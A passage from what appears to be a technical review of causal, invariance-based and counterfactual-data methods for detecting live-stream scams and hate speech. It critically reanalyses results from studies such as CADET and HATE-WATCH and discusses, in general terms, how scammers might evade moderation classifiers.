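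Horowitz and Rosenfeld's method uses both causal and non-causal features and estimates how a response to the classifier will change the label. They tested it on spam and card-fraud data with simulated labels and responses. It reached 92.4% accuracy on spam and 86.6% on card fraud, while ordinary repeated retraining was unstable and reached 77.2% and 75.8%. Retraining on causal features alone improved over time, but much less than their method did. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (2026) argues that causal classifiers are robust to strategic responses, but also cites earlier work on the information lost by using only invariant features.

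### Whether intent is harder to hide

The best argument for intent-based detection is that a scam has to reach and persuade its victims. A scammer can drop the lottery story but must still give viewers an instruction they can follow and a reason to follow it. Hiding the instruction from a classifier usually hides it from some viewers too, just as heavily altered wording is harder to understand. This lowers the scam's income, and better rewriting tools do not prevent the loss. Even successful evasion is less profitable. In the table, hiding the core at a cost of 4 leaves the scammer with 3, while changing the story leaves 6. A scam that would earn less than 8 would not hide its core, so the classifier would still catch 80% of such scams.

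But a scammer may still gain by hiding an instruction that the scam depends on, even if most victims then miss it. Suppose losing victims is the only drawback of hiding the instruction. The visible scam has an expected payoff of 2, and the hidden one has a payoff of 7 times the share of victims it keeps. Hiding the instruction is therefore worthwhile if the scam keeps more than 2/7 of its victims, or about 29%.

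The best argument against intent-based detection is that scammers can keep their aim but move the signs of it out of the data the classifier reads. A host can run a harmless show and have an accomplice contact viewers later through another app. Several accounts can share the work, as in the football streams that lead viewers to betting, so that each looks ordinary on its own. The Douyin models read the first 30 minutes of a session, so a host can also wait until minute 31 to make the pitch and lose only the viewers who have already left. In Horowitz and Rosenfeld's terms, each tactic turns an observed cause into an unobserved one. As scammers evade the classifier this way, honest shops will still send viewers to outside sites, so a growing share of flagged sessions will be harmless.

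Both arguments depend on the costs of changing features, which are inputs to the models. Hardt and colleagues assigned these costs by judgement, and Horowitz and Rosenfeld set them so that about half of the data points would move in the first round. A platform could estimate some of them, for example from the share of viewers who follow an instruction that arrives late or in a private message. Intent cues probably cost more to change than a cover story, but how much more depends partly on what the platform observes.

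Linking accounts or reading longer sessions would make hiding less worthwhile. If half the audience leaves between minutes 30 and 60, reading the first hour would cut the expected payoff of waiting from 7 to 3.5. The host would still do better by waiting, since making the pitch early yields only 2. The platform would also catch other scams later, after more viewers had followed the hosts' instructions.

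## Experiments with invariance penalties and edited training examples

Researchers have tested two kinds of causal method on harmful content, invariance penalties and edited training examples. Invariance penalties use differences between groups of training examples. Edited examples are new training data in which a person or a language model has changed one part of a text and left the rest alone. Neither method requires a model to keep intent and packaging in separate parts of its internal vector.

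### Toxic comments in known groups

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues ran an early large test of the penalties in WILDS, a set of benchmarks for distribution shift published in 2021. One of its datasets, CivilComments, has about 450,000 online comments labeled for toxicity and for mentions of eight demographic identities, such as Muslim or female. Because some identities come up often in toxic comments, a classifier can learn to treat the mention itself as a sign of toxicity. The benchmark therefore measures accuracy for each of the 16 combinations of identity and toxicity label and reports the lowest.

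A model trained the ordinary way classified 92% of comments correctly overall but only 56% in its worst group. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) raised the worst-group figure to 66%, as did CORAL, which makes the variances and correlations of a model's features match across environments. Group-robust training raised it to 70%. All three methods lowered overall accuracy by two to four percentage points.

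The penalties probably contributed little. The IRM and CORAL runs also sampled equally from four groups, defined by whether a comment was toxic and whether it mentioned Black people, and equal sampling without a penalty also reached 66%. *Simple Data Balancing Achieves Competitive Worst-Group-Accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2022) similarly found that balancing the data did about as well as more elaborate methods on four datasets, including CivilComments. Resampling alone was also enough in the toy case of lottery scams.

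CivilComments is also a favourable setting because the researchers knew which spurious cue to worry about and had a label for it on every comment. A platform facing a new scam story doesn't know which cue to worry about and has no labels for it.

### Nine methods on Douyin

Qiao and colleagues tested nine general-purpose methods on live-stream fraud by adding each to AC-MIL, the strongest of their backbones. The table gives results on the later test sets, which are from September for models trained on the May dataset and October for models trained on the June dataset. The false positive rates are for a threshold that catches 90% of harmful sessions.

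| Method | Approach | September PR-AUC | October PR-AUC | September false positives | October false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC-MIL alone | Ordinary training | 0.7045 | 0.6858 | 17.1% | 21.3% |
| IRM | Requires one classifier to suit every environment | 0.7098 | 0.6905 | 17.7% | 21.6% |
| VREx | Penalises differences in loss | 0.6999 | 0.6852 | 18.4% | 22.3% |
| IB-IRM | IRM with a limit on the information in the features | 0.7103 | 0.6849 | 17.8% | 21.4% |
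| Mixup | Trains on blends of two sessions and their labels | 0.7062 | 0.6851 | 17.8% | 20.0% |
| CORAL | Matches feature statistics across environments | 0.7070 | 0.6940 | 17.7% | 22.1% |
| GroupDRO | Minimises the worst environment's loss | 0.7127 | 0.6873 | 17.9% | 21.6% |
| ASGDRO | Looks for a solution that is stable in every environment | 0.7144 | 0.6884 | 17.7% | 22.0% |
| EIIL | Infers environments that break IRM's condition | 0.7076 | 0.6877 | 17.4% | 22.3% |
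| FOIL | Infers environments from time-series data | 0.7097 | 0.6828 | 17.1% | 21.1% |

The best gains in PR-AUC over plain AC-MIL are 0.0099 in September and 0.0082 in October. Each recovers less than a fifth of what AC-MIL lost between its in-distribution test and the later test. Four of the nine methods score below plain AC-MIL in October. From September to October, ASGDRO falls from first to third and CORAL rises from seventh to first. Some of these differences may be noise. The October test has about 1,500 harmful sessions, so the standard error of a single PR-AUC is roughly 0.012. Comparing two models on the same sessions is more precise, but Qiao and colleagues mark statistical significance only for their own method.

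Most of the methods raised more false alarms than AC-MIL alone. When catching 90% of harmful sessions, eight of the nine flagged more harmless sessions in September, and FOIL flagged the same share. In October, only Mixup and FOIL flagged fewer. A platform that needs high recall would have gained little from any of the methods.

The experiment is a weak test of the penalties, however, because the researchers had no record of each session's story and instead defined the environments as consecutive blocks of days in the training period. The May dataset has four environments (20–23 May, 24–27 May, 28–31 May and 1–3 June), and the June dataset has three (4–6, 7–8 and 9–10 June). Seven of the nine methods used these blocks, while EIIL and FOIL inferred their own environments.

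Scammers may not change their stories much within a week or two, which would leave a penalty little variation to use. In the toy case, IRMv1 selected the stable cue once its penalty weight λ exceeded about 33. If the share of scams with lottery talk had been 81% in one week and 79% in the other, instead of 90% and 70%, λ would have had to exceed about 3,300, because the penalty depends on the square of the difference. Chance variation would also hide such a small change. Each two-day block in the June dataset has about 2,000 harmful sessions, so an estimated share of 80% would have a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points.

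The blocks may also differ in ways unrelated to packaging. The middle block of the June dataset, 7–8 June 2025, was a weekend, and the blocks on either side were weekdays. A penalty could therefore have trained the model to ignore differences between weekend and weekday audiences.

These results show that splitting a short training period by date doesn't help much, but not how the penalties would perform if the environments contained different stories. Blocks several months apart might contain more variety, but they would also differ in season, enforcement and labelling standards.

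### What an edited example teaches

Edited examples add variation that a platform's own data may lack. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton introduced the best-known form in 2020 by paying people to reverse the sentiment of film reviews with as few changes as possible. Researchers call the result counterfactually augmented data.

Suppose a host announces a lottery and tells the winners to message an assistant outside the platform. An editor changes only the instruction, so that the prizes now arrive with the winners' orders, and labels the new version harmless. The classifier gives each cue a weight, adds up the weights of the cues in a session and converts the total into a score. It scores the original 0.9 and the edited version 0.6, because lottery talk raises both. With the usual training loss, each example changes the weight of every cue it contains in proportion to

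*y* − *ŷ*

The original is labeled 1, so it raises the weights of lottery talk and outside contact by 0.1 each, in arbitrary units. The edited version is labeled 0, so it lowers the weight of lottery talk by 0.6. Overall, the weight of lottery talk falls by 0.5 and the weight of outside contact rises by 0.1. The pair trains the classifier to separate harmful from harmless by the instruction rather than the lottery talk.

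An edit that keeps the label works differently. Suppose the editor keeps the instruction, replaces the lottery with a job offer and labels the result harmful. If the classifier scores this version 0.2, training raises the weight of outside contact by 0.9 across the two examples, but also that of job talk by 0.8. The classifier then catches the job-offer scam partly because job talk raises the harm score, which would lead it to flag honest employers too. Adding honest job adverts to the training data would counter this. Penalizing any difference between the two versions' scores would also help, by drawing the weights of lottery talk and job talk together.

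Edits that flip the label work best when they are made in both directions. In the toy case, 80 of 100 harmful sessions mention a lottery, as do 10 of 100 harmless ones. If editors make a harmless version of every harmful session, 45% of the harmless class mentions a lottery, but 80% of the harmful class still does. If they also make a harmful version of every harmless session, the share is 45% in both classes, and mentioning a lottery no longer predicts the label. Many datasets have edits in only one direction, partly because writing new harmful content creates problems.

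Automatic editing is easiest when a single word determines the label. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals*, studied book and film reviews. In their example, a classifier had learned to treat "free" as a sign of a negative review because people often wrote that a free book was boring. Their program replaced "boring" with its antonym "interesting" and reversed the label, which made "free" equally common in both classes. With only about 50 label-determining words chosen by people, this method produced a classifier about as accurate as one trained on 1,700 reviews edited by hand. An instruction to message an assistant has no antonym, so harmful content usually needs a more substantial rewrite.

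### Sexism and hate speech

Sen, Samory and colleagues (2021), in *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?*, tested human edits on harmful language. They replaced part of the original training data with edited posts, so that both versions of each classifier trained on the same number of examples. For hate speech, half the training posts were edits, in both directions. For sexism, a quarter were, all of them harmless versions of sexist posts. The out-of-distribution test was a separate dataset from other researchers, and no test set contained edited posts. These are the results for BERT, a pretrained language model:

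| Task | Training data | Macro-F1, same dataset | Macro-F1, other dataset | Harmful-class F1, other dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism | Originals only | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Sexism | With edits | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Hate speech | Originals only | 0.98 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Hate speech | With edits | 0.93 | 0.66 | 0.62 |

Training on edited examples lowered accuracy on familiar data and raised it on the other dataset in both tasks. A simple word-counting classifier showed the same pattern, with a much larger drop on familiar hate speech, from 0.92 to 0.72.

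The large gain for sexism comes partly from flagging posts more readily. The two F1 scores and the number of posts in each class imply that edits raised recall on the other dataset from about 30% to 57%, and the false positive rate from about 12% to 25%. If the scores in each class follow bell curves of equal width, lowering the first classifier's threshold to reach the same 25% false positive rate would have raised its recall to about 50%, which is most of the improvement. For hate speech, recall rose only from about 60% to 65%, but the false positive rate stayed near 33%, so a change of threshold does not explain the gain.

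Another test in the same study, closer to repackaging, used a program to replace words in posts with synonyms while keeping each post's label. Macro-F1 for sexism fell by 4 points with edited training examples and by 6 without them. For hate speech, it fell by 8 points with edited examples, from 0.93 to 0.85, and by only 2 without them. Sen and colleagues conclude that edited examples neither help nor harm performance on such posts, but the hate-speech result suggests that they can harm it. Scores hardly changed for any classifier when a program swapped one named person or place for another.

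The gain on another dataset is therefore weak evidence about repackaged content. Another dataset differs in its sources, topics and labelling rules, but nobody wrote its posts to escape the classifier. Learning where annotators draw the line between harmful and harmless may help a classifier handle those differences without helping it much when someone rewords a harmful post.

### Human and model editors

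Human editing is slow and expensive, so *People Make Better Edits* (Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues, 2023) compared human edits with those of three language models: Polyjuice (based on GPT-2), Flan-T5 and early ChatGPT. The researchers trained classifiers on equal amounts of data and tested them on four other datasets for sexism and five for hate speech, including a set of deliberately difficult posts for each. Human edits gave the best average result for hate speech, and a mixture of human and model edits gave the best for sexism. ChatGPT's edits came close to the human ones, but those of Polyjuice and Flan-T5 did poorly.

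Many model edits failed to change the label. Flan-T5, for instance, changed a claim that men are "more" willing than women to take risks to "less" willing, which is still a stereotype. Two of the researchers labelled 100 edits from each model for each task without looking at the originals. Across all three models, 57% of the sexism edits and 70% of the hate-speech edits had the wrong label. ChatGPT's failure rates were 14% and 42%, which implies rates of about 79% and 84% for the other two models combined.

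The comparison favours the human editors because other people had checked their edits and removed the invalid ones. Sen and colleagues deliberately left the model edits unchecked before training to see how a fully automatic process would perform. The results therefore support the title's claim better for checked human edits against unchecked model edits than for human writing against model writing. For hate speech, half the training examples were edits, so about a fifth of the labels in the ChatGPT training set were probably wrong. A classifier trained on that set still did better on other datasets than one trained only on originals, which suggests that checked ChatGPT edits would have done better still.

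ChatGPT also made larger edits than people did, altering an average of 11.6 words or word pieces per sexist post and 14.5 per hate-speech post, compared with 2.4 and 6.7 for people. Larger edits give the classifier more ways to tell the two versions apart, some of them irrelevant, such as ChatGPT's polite phrasing. Today's language models are much more capable and would probably fail less often, but a platform would still have to check whether a rewrite reversed the label and what else it changed.

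### False alarms about identity

An edit that successfully makes a harmful example harmless can still lead a classifier to rely on the wrong feature. In an example from the 2021 study, "Females should not commentate on sport" becomes harmless when "AI" replaces "Females". The two sentences differ only in that word, so a classifier can fit the pair by treating a word for women as a sign of sexism.

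Edits of this kind also helped most on the other dataset. Sen and colleagues call an edit construct-driven if it changes a word directly related to the concept, such as a gender word in a sexist post. Other edits use general methods such as adding a negation. Construct-driven edits made up 79% of the sexism edits and gave better results than the general ones, particularly for sexism.

The same group tested this risk in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias* (2022), using harmless posts that contained gender or identity terms. Classifiers trained with edited examples wrongly flagged more of these posts than classifiers trained only on the originals, and construct-driven edits made the problem worse. A wider variety of edits reduced it. These false alarms affect people discussing their own identity or objecting to abuse, and an average score on another dataset can easily hide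 them.

In the 2023 study, researchers estimated how much each edited post's text helped a model predict its label. Edits that made a post hateful by adding an identity term were easier to learn than other hateful edits. This suggests that the models were using the term as a shortcut, which may be how this association forms.

A fraud classifier could make the same mistake. If every harmless version of a scam removes the word "assistant", the classifier may learn to flag the word, even though honest shops also have assistants. Some edits would need to keep the word and change what the assistant does, for example to answering a question about sizes in the platform's own chat.

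### Evidence that nobody edited

A minimal edit changes just enough to flip the label, which may leave other evidence of harm in place. For example, an editor may judge a session harmless after removing the instruction to contact an assistant, but the edited version may still contain planted viewers who claim to have earned money. Those claims then appear under both labels, so the classifier learns to ignore them.

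Joshi and He found in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2022) that editing training examples helps a model learn the reliable features that editors change, but can stop it from learning reliable features that they leave unchanged. Edits can also strengthen spurious correlations already in the data. They attribute the weak results of edited data to editors' tendency to make the same few kinds of change.

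Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, analyse the trade-off for a linear classifier with normally distributed features. Let *e* be the strength of the causal evidence that editors change, *u* the strength of the causal evidence they leave alone and *r* the strength of the spurious cue. An ideal classifier uses *e* and *u*. Ordinary training uses all three, and training on edited pairs uses only *e*. The similarity of each to the ideal, where 1 is a perfect match, is

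ordinary training: 1 / √(1 + *r*² / (*e*² + *u*²))

edited pairs: 1 / √(1 + *u*² / *e*²)

If all three strengths are equal, ordinary training scores 0.82 and edited pairs score 0.71, so editing makes the classifier worse by this measure. If the unedited evidence is only half as strong as the other two, ordinary training scores 0.75 and edited pairs score 0.89, so editing helps. The measure does not account for how far the spurious cue changes later. If scammers abandon lotteries altogether, a classifier that relies on mentions of lotteries may do worse than expected from its similarity score.

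Training on narrow edits leaves a classifier especially vulnerable to people who adapt. A classifier trained on pairs that differ only in the on-air instruction will rely heavily on that instruction. Once scammers move the instruction to a private message, the planted comments may be the best remaining evidence, but the edits have trained the classifier to ignore them.

Fan and colleagues propose combining both kinds of method as a remedy. They treat the original and edited examples as two environments and apply the IRM penalty, so that the model keeps evidence that predicts the label in both. They also penalise differences between the two versions of each example in the part of the model's vector that does not affect its prediction. These environments differ by design in how common the spurious cues are under each label, unlike the blocks of days on Douyin.

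*Improving the Out-of-Distribution Generalization Capability of Language Models* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports modest gains in tests on film reviews. A BERT model trained on the original reviews averaged 85.4% accuracy on three other review datasets. Adding human edits raised this to 89.0%, and the two penalties raised it to 90.1%. Accuracy on the original kind of film review fell from 88.9% to 84.7% with the penalties added. The quality of the edits mattered more than the penalties. When automatic edits replaced the human ones, one set gave an average of 86.8% and another gave 81.2%, the latter lower than with no edits.

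Some of the benefit of edits may come from having more data. When Fan and colleagues compared edited examples with an equal number of additional unedited ones, the edited examples did not always work better. Their experiments cover sentiment and the logical relation between sentences, not harmful content. A moderation team deciding how to use its reviewers' time would need the same comparison, because labelling an ordinary post usually takes less effort than rewriting one and checking the result.

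### Rewriting only the violating words

*Disarming Strategic Text* (Meisheri, Hassan and colleagues, 2025), a NeurIPS workshop paper, describes a method from Microsoft that adds automatic checks to the editing process. Several language models mark the span, or stretch of words, that makes a text break the rules, and the method uses agreement between them to choose the span. A model then rewrites only that span to comply with the written policy. Finally, a model classifies the full rewritten text, and the method keeps the example only if the label has changed from violating to compliant.

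An invented advert says, "Lose weight with our tea. Guaranteed to cure diabetes." If the models agree on the second sentence, the rewrite might be "Talk to your doctor about diabetes." This is a *hard negative*, a harmless example that closely resembles a harmful one. Because the policy guides the rewrite, the new sentence can keep the word "diabetes" and change the claim, which lowers the risk that the classifier learns to flag the topic.

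The final check addresses the main failure in the 2023 comparison, where ChatGPT's rewrites were often still hateful. But a model's verdict can differ from a reviewer's. If the models make the same mistakes, they can agree on the wrong span and then approve a rewrite that still breaks the rules. Requiring the models to agree may also remove the ambiguous cases that a classifier most needs to learn from. A violation that is spread across a whole text, such as a gradual attempt to win someone's trust, may have no single span to mark.

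Meisheri and colleagues tested the method on real advert-moderation data and on toxic comments. They report fewer spurious correlations, better resistance to adversarial trigger words and gains in PR-AUC of up to 6.3 points. The best proportion of edited examples differed between tasks, so a platform would have to find its own, and that proportion might no longer be best after the content shifts.

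The rewrites turn violations into compliant text, so they mainly teach a classifier what not to flag. They provide harmless examples with suspicious packaging but don't show harmful content in new packaging. They would help the classifier catch a scam with an unfamiliar story only indirectly, if it learned to rely more on the violating words and those words also appeared in the new scam.

Some newer training methods generate both kinds. In *Summarize, Judge, Refine (2026)*, a model reads a post together with the web page it leads to and writes alternative summaries of the page. Some are hard negatives, and others are *hard positives*, which describe a misleading page that is easy to mistake for an honest one. The possible scenarios include offers that do not match the post, confusion between brands, and redirects to something else. Hard positives are closer to what a scammer produces when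 repackaging a scam. However, the instructions limit the model to scenarios from a fixed catalogue that are plausible for the page, so a new kind of deception would appear in the training data only after somebody added it to the catalogue.

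## Latent counterfactual methods for hate speech

Training on edited examples requires someone to write a second version of each post. Latent counterfactual methods try to make the edit inside the model instead. They assign one latent factor to the writer's hateful intent and others to features such as style, then change the style factor and leave intent alone. CADET is the fullest example for hate speech. It follows three earlier methods from overlapping teams at Arizona State University, PEACE, CATCH and HATE-WATCH, which are meant to make a classifier trained on one platform work on others.

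### Three cross-platform methods

*PEACE* (Sheth, Kumarage and colleagues, 2023) detects hate speech using two cues meant to hold on any platform, a post's sentiment and its aggression. Two existing language models, one for each cue, give each word a weight, and their parameters stay fixed. A small network combines the weights, and the classifier multiplies its own word vectors by the result. As the paper presents it, the final step uses only the vector for the whole post, so the cues can change the score only by changing that vector's length.

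The researchers trained PEACE on each of five collections in turn (from Gab, Reddit, Wikipedia, Facebook, and a mixture of Twitter, Reddit and YouTube) and tested it on the other four. Its macro-F1 averages 0.70 over these 20 tests, compared with 0.87 on the collection it was trained on. HateXplain and HateBERT, two versions of BERT with extra training on hateful content, average 0.65 and 0.64 on the same tests.

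Some of this gain may come from extra data, because the aggression model had already been trained on labelled posts for a very similar task. Aggression also depends partly on presentation, since a writer can express the same prejudice politely. In Facebook comments, Sheth and colleagues found that PEACE made more errors on insults, which were often implicit, than on calls for violence.

*Causality Guided Disentanglement for Cross-Platform Hate Speech Detection* (Sheth, Moraffah and colleagues, 2024) introduces CATCH, which separates the target of the hate from everything else. The idea is that the common targets differ between platforms, but people attack them in similar ways everywhere. Training requires a target label for every post, and many datasets lack these labels.

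HATE-WATCH removes that requirement. Sheth, Kumarage and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Platform Hate Speech Detection with Weakly Supervised Causal Disentanglement*, let the model guess the target and give each guess a weight between 0, for a guess spread evenly over all groups, and 1, for complete certainty. Among the confident guesses, training moves posts with the same guessed target closer together and pushes the others apart. The hate classifier uses only the remaining, "causal" part of the vector. These are macro-F1 scores from the HATE-WATCH experiments, where the last column averages 12 tests across Gab, YouTube, X and Reddit:

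| Method | Factor it uses or separates | Labels needed besides hate | Gab to YouTube | YouTube to Gab | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateBERT | None | None | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| PEACE | Sentiment and aggression | None for the posts themselves | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| CATCH | Target | Target of each post | 0.66 | 0.56 | – |
| HATE-WATCH | Target, as guessed by the model | None | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

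CATCH has no valid average score because the X and Reddit data have no target labels. The published average of 0.18 counts the missing scores as zeros. When GPT-4 labelled the targets instead, CATCH scored 0.60 on YouTube and 0.51 on Gab. GPT-4 got 15–20% of the targets wrong, which may explain these scores.

The gains are small, and a cross-platform test cannot show what caused them because too much differs between platforms. The share of hateful posts ranges from 37% on X to 76% on Gab, and the X data count merely offensive tweets as hateful. A method could do better because it handles a new class balance or labelling rule well, even if it has not separated the target from other features of the post.

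### CADET's causal graph

*Causality Guided Representation Learning for Cross-Style Hate Speech Detection* (Zhao, Wan and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a classifier trained on explicit hate, such as slurs and open insults, can recognise implicit hate, which relies on sarcasm, stereotypes or coded language. This problem is closer to repackaging. The paper introduced CADET and appeared at the ACM Web Conference in 2026.

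CADET's causal graph has four hidden causes. The writer's motivation, the target and the style produce the post. The fourth cause, context, covers the platform's rules and users and wider political events, and it influences the other three. Of the four, only motivation and context directly affect the label. Rewriting an insult as a sarcastic remark therefore leaves the label unchanged if the motivation and context stay the same.

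The graph shows how style can become a spurious cue. If a strict platform pushes people towards sarcasm and a lax one does not, the link between slurs and the label will differ between the two platforms. But the graph also makes the correct label depend on the platform, while CADET predicts the label from motivation alone. If two platforms have different rules about the same post, the classifier cannot label it correctly for both.

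In a 2026 workshop version of the paper, Zhao, Wan and colleagues add a "true" motivation, unaffected by context, as the factor to learn. They assume this independence from context, which is doubtful if people who want to post hate choose platforms that tolerate it. Neither version's causal graph has an arrow from motivation to style, although a writer may choose irony to recruit newcomers. LPCD, which Qiao and colleagues developed for live-stream fraud, starts from such a link between aim and presentation.

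### One post, step by step

An invented post reads, "Women are idiots and shouldn't be allowed to vote." Its labels are hateful, explicit and aimed at gender. The language model RoBERTa turns the post into a single vector, and small networks use that vector to infer the four factors, which are context, motivation, target and style. For context and motivation, a network predicts the centre and spread of a bell curve in each dimension, and the model draws 256 values for context and 768 for motivation from those curves. Target and style are each chosen from a list, with a probability for each option. The style network might give "explicit" a probability of 0.95, and the target network might give "gender" 0.9.

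CADET then combines the context factor with each of the other three, and an adversary, another small network, tries to recover the context from each result. If *u* is the context factor and *û*ᵢ is the adversary's estimate of it from factor *i*, then

adversarial loss = Σᵢ ‖*û*ᵢ − *u*‖², where *i* is motivation, target or style

The adversary learns to reduce this error, while the rest of the model learns to increase it. If the motivation factor revealed that the post came from a lax platform, training would push the model to remove that information. However, the model gets no label for the platform or any other part of the context. The other losses determine what the context factor encodes, and the non-identifiability result for unlabelled factors gives no reason to expect it to match the context in the graph.

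A second loss discourages overlap between factors. CADET projects each one to a vector *p* of 128 numbers and calculates, for each pair,

overlap = (*p*ᵢ · *p*ⱼ / (‖*p*ᵢ‖ ‖*p*ⱼ‖))²

The overlap is 0 if the two vectors are at right angles and 1 if they point in the same or opposite directions. The orthogonality loss gives more weight to pairs that include context. It is weaker than it looks, because training also adjusts the projections. The motivation and style representations could both encode the word "idiots", and the model could still project them to vectors at right angles.

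One classifier predicts hate from the motivation factor alone, and two others predict the target and the style, each from its own factor. A decoder rebuilds the post from all four factors, so that together they keep its content.

The counterfactual step changes style from explicit to implicit and leaves the other three factors as they were. The new set should describe the same contempt in another form, perhaps a joke that women would need a simpler ballot paper. If *C* is the hate classifier, *m* the original motivation factor and *m*′ the motivation factor after the flip, then

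consistency loss = (*C*(*m*) − *C*(*m*′))²

As printed, this loss is always zero. The flip does not alter motivation, so *m*′ equals *m*. If the original post scores 0.97, its counterfactual also scores 0.97, and the model learns nothing from the comparison. The released code may calculate the loss differently, for example by turning the flipped factors into text and inferring the motivation again. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, could also make the two scores differ, but the loss would then penalise noise rather than sensitivity to style.

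The flip does affect a separate cycle loss. The decoder writes a post from the flipped factors, and the encoder infers factors from that post. A second flip then restores the original style, and the loss measures how well the decoder recovers the original words. It does not measure whether the intermediate post is implicit or still hateful.

### Scores across styles

Zhao and colleagues used four datasets. IsHate combines posts from several platforms, the Implicit Hate Corpus (IHC) contains tweets from extremist groups, AbuseEval contains other tweets, and DynaHate contains posts that people wrote to fool classifiers. Within each dataset, they trained on one style and tested on the other, so the source of the posts varies less than in a cross-platform test.

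The table gives the published F1 scores. The shares of hateful posts come from the splits that the researchers released on Hugging Face as the *Implicit-Explicit Hate Speech Corpus (IE-HSC)*. "Flag all" is the hateful-class F1 that a classifier would get by labeling every post hateful, calculated from those shares.

| Test | Hateful posts | Flag all | BERT | PEACE | HATE-WATCH | CADET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
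| **Explicit to implicit** | | | | | | |
| IsHate | 67.4% | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| IHC | 35.5% | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| AbuseEval | 14.0% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| DynaHate | 49.6% | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| **Implicit to explicit** | | | | | | |
| IsHate | 86.3% | 0.93 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IHC | 70.8% | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
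| AbuseEval | 98.1% | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| DynaHate | 65.6% | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.91 |

From explicit to implicit, the direction that matters more for evasion, CADET leads on all four datasets and averages 0.815, compared with 0.70 for HATE-WATCH. In the other direction, CADET does better than flagging everything only on DynaHate. On AbuseEval, 578 of the 589 explicit test posts are hateful, so flagging them all gives a precision of 0.98, a recall of 1.00 and an F1 of 0.99. CADET has exactly these scores, which means it recognised no more than about two of the 11 harmless posts. (The paper's text gives its F1 on this test as 0.90, not 0.99.)

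The class balance may also explain why BERT did badly. AbuseEval's explicit training split is 98.8% hateful, with about 28 harmless posts among 2,353, and a model trained on it flagged practically every implicit test post. After training on the implicit split, which is 14.7% hateful, BERT missed more than half of the explicit hate. Zhao and colleagues attribute both failures to reliance on surface words, but a model that had only learned how common hate was in its training data would fail the same way.

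CADET's training corrected for class imbalance by sampling the two classes equally and giving the rarer one more weight. The researchers trained the baselines with each model's recommended settings, which may not have included such a correction. In the earlier experiments on toxic comments, balanced sampling alone did as well as an invariance penalty. The natural control is therefore a BERT model trained with balanced sampling. Without it, CADET's lead over BERT is weak evidence that its latent factors help.

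The released splits contain 62,022 IsHate posts, while the paper lists 29,116. Altered copies may account for the extra posts, since the original dataset by Ocampo, Sviridova and colleagues (2023) has a field for the method that produced each augmented message. If copies of one post ended up in both the training and test data, the IsHate scores would be too high.

### Two kinds of F1 in one comparison

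Zhao and colleagues label their scores macro-F1, but some are F1 scores for the hateful class only. On AbuseEval's implicit posts, BERT has a precision of 0.14 and a recall of 1.00, which gives the published F1 of 0.25. Its macro-F1 would be about 0.12, because a model that flags everything scores zero on the harmless class. CADET's 0.99 on the explicit posts is also a hateful-class score.

HATE-WATCH's published precision of 0.71 and recall of 0.69 on those explicit posts cannot be scores for the hateful class on this test set. Catching 69% of the 578 hateful posts would mean about 399 correct flags, and a precision of 0.71 would then require about 163 false alarms, but the set has only 11 harmless posts. The scores for PEACE, HateBERT and HateXplain are impossible for the same reason. All four models' scores are probably averages over the two classes, although they could also come from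 different test data.

If CADET's scores are all for the hateful class and HATE-WATCH's are all averages, a fair comparison needs CADET's macro-F1. Its published precision and recall, together with the share of hateful posts, are enough for an estimate:

| Dataset | HATE-WATCH, explicit to implicit | CADET, explicit to implicit | HATE-WATCH, implicit to explicit | CADET, implicit to explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
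| IsHate | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| IHC | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| AbuseEval | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.50–0.65 |
| DynaHate | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.85 |

On this reading, CADET's advantage from explicit to implicit grows on three datasets and disappears on IsHate. From implicit to explicit, CADET falls behind HATE-WATCH on three of the four datasets. The predictions for each post would show which reading is right.

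Two other baselines add little to the comparison. ShieldGemma 2B, a moderation model, has identical scores in both directions on three datasets, even though the two directions use different test posts. Llama Prompt Guard 2 scores close to zero almost everywhere, but it is built to detect attempts to manipulate a language model through its prompt, not hate speech.

### Removing parts of CADET

Zhao and colleagues retrained CADET without some of its losses to find out which ones matter. Removing the consistency loss lowered F1 from 0.99 to 0.75, the largest drop from any single removal, and they conclude that this loss is the most important for keeping predictions stable across styles. This result is hard to reconcile with the printed formula for the consistency loss, which always gives zero.

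The test is also a poor one. The full model's precision, recall and F1 match CADET's results on only one of the eight tests in the main comparison, the AbuseEval test, in which 98.1% of posts are hateful. Every reduced version has a precision of 0.97 or 0.98, about what random flagging would achieve there. The versions differ in how many posts they flag. Without the consistency loss, CADET caught 61% of the hateful posts instead of all of them, but a lower threshold could have recovered the rest with almost no loss of precision.

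Removing more losses often lowered F1 less. Removing seven, including the consistency loss, gave an F1 of 0.89, compared with 0.75 for removing the consistency loss alone. Removing the reconstruction loss lowered F1 to 0.86, but removing it together with the loss that keeps the factors close to standard bell curves left F1 at 0.99. The version with the lowest F1, 0.70, kept the consistency loss. Interactions between losses could explain this pattern, but so could differences between training runs in how readily the model flagged posts. Repeating the experiment on AbuseEval's implicit posts, where flagging every post scores only 0.25, would be much more informative.

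In plots of CADET's latent factors, hateful and harmless posts form separate groups in the motivation factor and overlap in the other three. This does not show that CADET has found the writer's intent either, because the hate classifier receives only the motivation factor, so training would produce this result in any case. The target factor also gave low probabilities, 0.01 and 0.10, to the targets that Zhao and colleagues say CADET identified in two example posts.

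### The test on 375 rewritten posts

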